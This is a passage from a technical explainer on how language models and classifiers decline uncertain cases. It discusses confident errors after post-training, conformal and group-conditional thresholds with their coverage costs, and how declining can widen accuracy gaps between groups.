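A confidence threshold cannot separate wrong answers from right ones when the model is equally confident in both. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found many such wrong answers in language models after post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and match people's preferences. They tested five models before and after this stage on about 22,000 factual questions. Post-training increased the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence by a factor of 10 to 35.

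After post-training, confident wrong answers increased much more than confident right ones. Before post-training, 3–4% of the answers with at least 95% confidence were wrong. Afterwards, 11–26% were wrong, depending on the model. Raising the threshold further helped only a little. Declining the least confident fifth of these answers raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for one model and from 73.8% to 79.3% for another. Asking again did not help much either, because about two-thirds of the confident errors recurred when the researchers sampled ten new answers. Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, judging by views of the relevant Wikipedia pages.

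In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Okutomi tested GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, on 532 yes-or-no questions. When the model had to answer, it was wrong with at least 80% confidence on 21.1% of the questions. When the prompt allowed it to decline, this fell to 2.8%, but the model answered only 42.7% of the questions and got a quarter of those wrong.

Okutomi tested whether confident errors can be caught by changing the input slightly and checking whether a model's internal state changes a lot. The test used three models other than GPT-4.1 mini and found no clear difference between the questions GPT-4.1 mini had confidently answered wrong and those it had confidently answered right. This is weak evidence about confident errors in general, because the three models may not have made the same mistakes as GPT-4.1 mini.

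Confident errors would also make the deferral example too optimistic. The example assumes that the imitator fails on 60% of the 100 hard cases it keeps, the same rate as on hard cases in general. If the selector relied on confidence and all 100 were confident errors, stake-weighted agreement would be 83% instead of 90%. Agreement on the cases the imitator keeps would still be 97.9%.

### Guarantees for the average and for each group

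*Conformal* methods choose the threshold in a way that comes with a statistical guarantee. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and how sure to be of staying below it, such as 95%.
2. Run the model on a set of calibration cases with known answers.
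3. For each possible threshold, count the cases the model would answer and its errors on them, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate.
4. Use the threshold with the highest coverage whose limit is acceptable.

The method makes no assumptions about how the model works or how good its confidence score is. If the score is poor, the model just has to decline more cases. But the calibration cases must resemble the future ones, and the guarantee covers only the average error. In the main example, the imitator disagrees with the expert on 3.95% of cases. If the acceptable rate is 5% and there are 2,000 calibration cases, the method will usually let the imitator answer every case, including the hard ones, on which it fails 60% of the time.

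The guarantee can also fail if hard cases become more common. Salem and colleagues calibrated models on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions from ARC-Challenge, then tested them on a set in which half were hard. They ran 500 trials with different random splits. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded the 10% limit.

| Model | Source of the difficulty groups | One threshold for all questions | One threshold per group |
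|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Its own confidence | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Another model's confidence | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Its own confidence | 32% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Another model's confidence | 36% | 2% |

Grouping questions by the model's own confidence is partly circular, since the threshold uses the same confidence. But the single threshold still failed in about a third of trials when another model was used to group the questions.

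*Group-conditional* methods guarantee a maximum error rate for each group. If an evaluator tests five groups and accepts a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion about each, the chance of at least one wrong conclusion can be as high as 25%. Salem and colleagues therefore divide the 5% among the groups. Each of the five groups then needs at least 44 answered cases without an error, instead of 29, to show that its error rate is below 10%. This guarantee therefore requires labels on hard cases, as stratified evaluation does.

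The guarantee for each group greatly reduces coverage. When Salem and colleagues used it in place of a single threshold, Qwen3-4B answered 48% of questions instead of 85%, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 48% instead of 70%. Their error rates fell to about 2%, well below the 10% limit, so the method was stricter than necessary. When the 5% was not divided, Qwen3-4B's coverage was 58%, and its error rate still never exceeded the limit. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, the models could answer almost no questions within a 10% limit. A guarantee for hard cases is useful only if the model can separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong, because otherwise it has to defer them all.

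Changing the prompt can also break the guarantee. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering but kept the old threshold, its error rate rose from 7% to 20%. Recalibrating brought it back to 7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

### Groups that benefit least from declining

Declining uncertain cases can make a model's remaining answers less accurate in some groups of cases, even as average accuracy improves. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading cue, such as the background in a photograph of a bird, usually gives the right answer. As the classifiers declined more cases, average accuracy rose on every dataset, but on CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell. On MultiNLI,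 where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, declining half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 to 20 points.

The worst groups contained a disproportionate number of confident errors. Suppose an imitator is right on 40 out of 100 hard cases but confident on only 10 of those 40, and that it is also confident on 30 of the 60 it gets wrong. If it declines every case it is unsure about, it keeps 40 cases and is right on 10, so its accuracy falls from 40% to 25%. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that if a group's distribution of confidence is symmetric and has a certain shape, the imitator's accuracy on that group before it declines any cases determines whether declining raises or lowers it.

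The group as a whole can still benefit if the declined cases go to a good expert. In this example, a perfect expert decides all 60 deferred cases correctly, so the system is right on 70 of the 100 cases instead of 40. But people who receive the imitator's own answer to a hard case now get a wrong answer three times out of four, while the higher average gives them more reason to trust it.

In one of the five datasets, the classifier had to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. As with collapsed lungs, it did worst on patients without a chest tube or other device, who might still be untreated. Letting it decline uncertain cases did not consistently improve its performance on this group.

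When Jones and colleagues trained the classifiers to be about equally accurate in each group, letting them decline cases helped every group. That training requires group labels, so it cannot help a group that nobody has identified.
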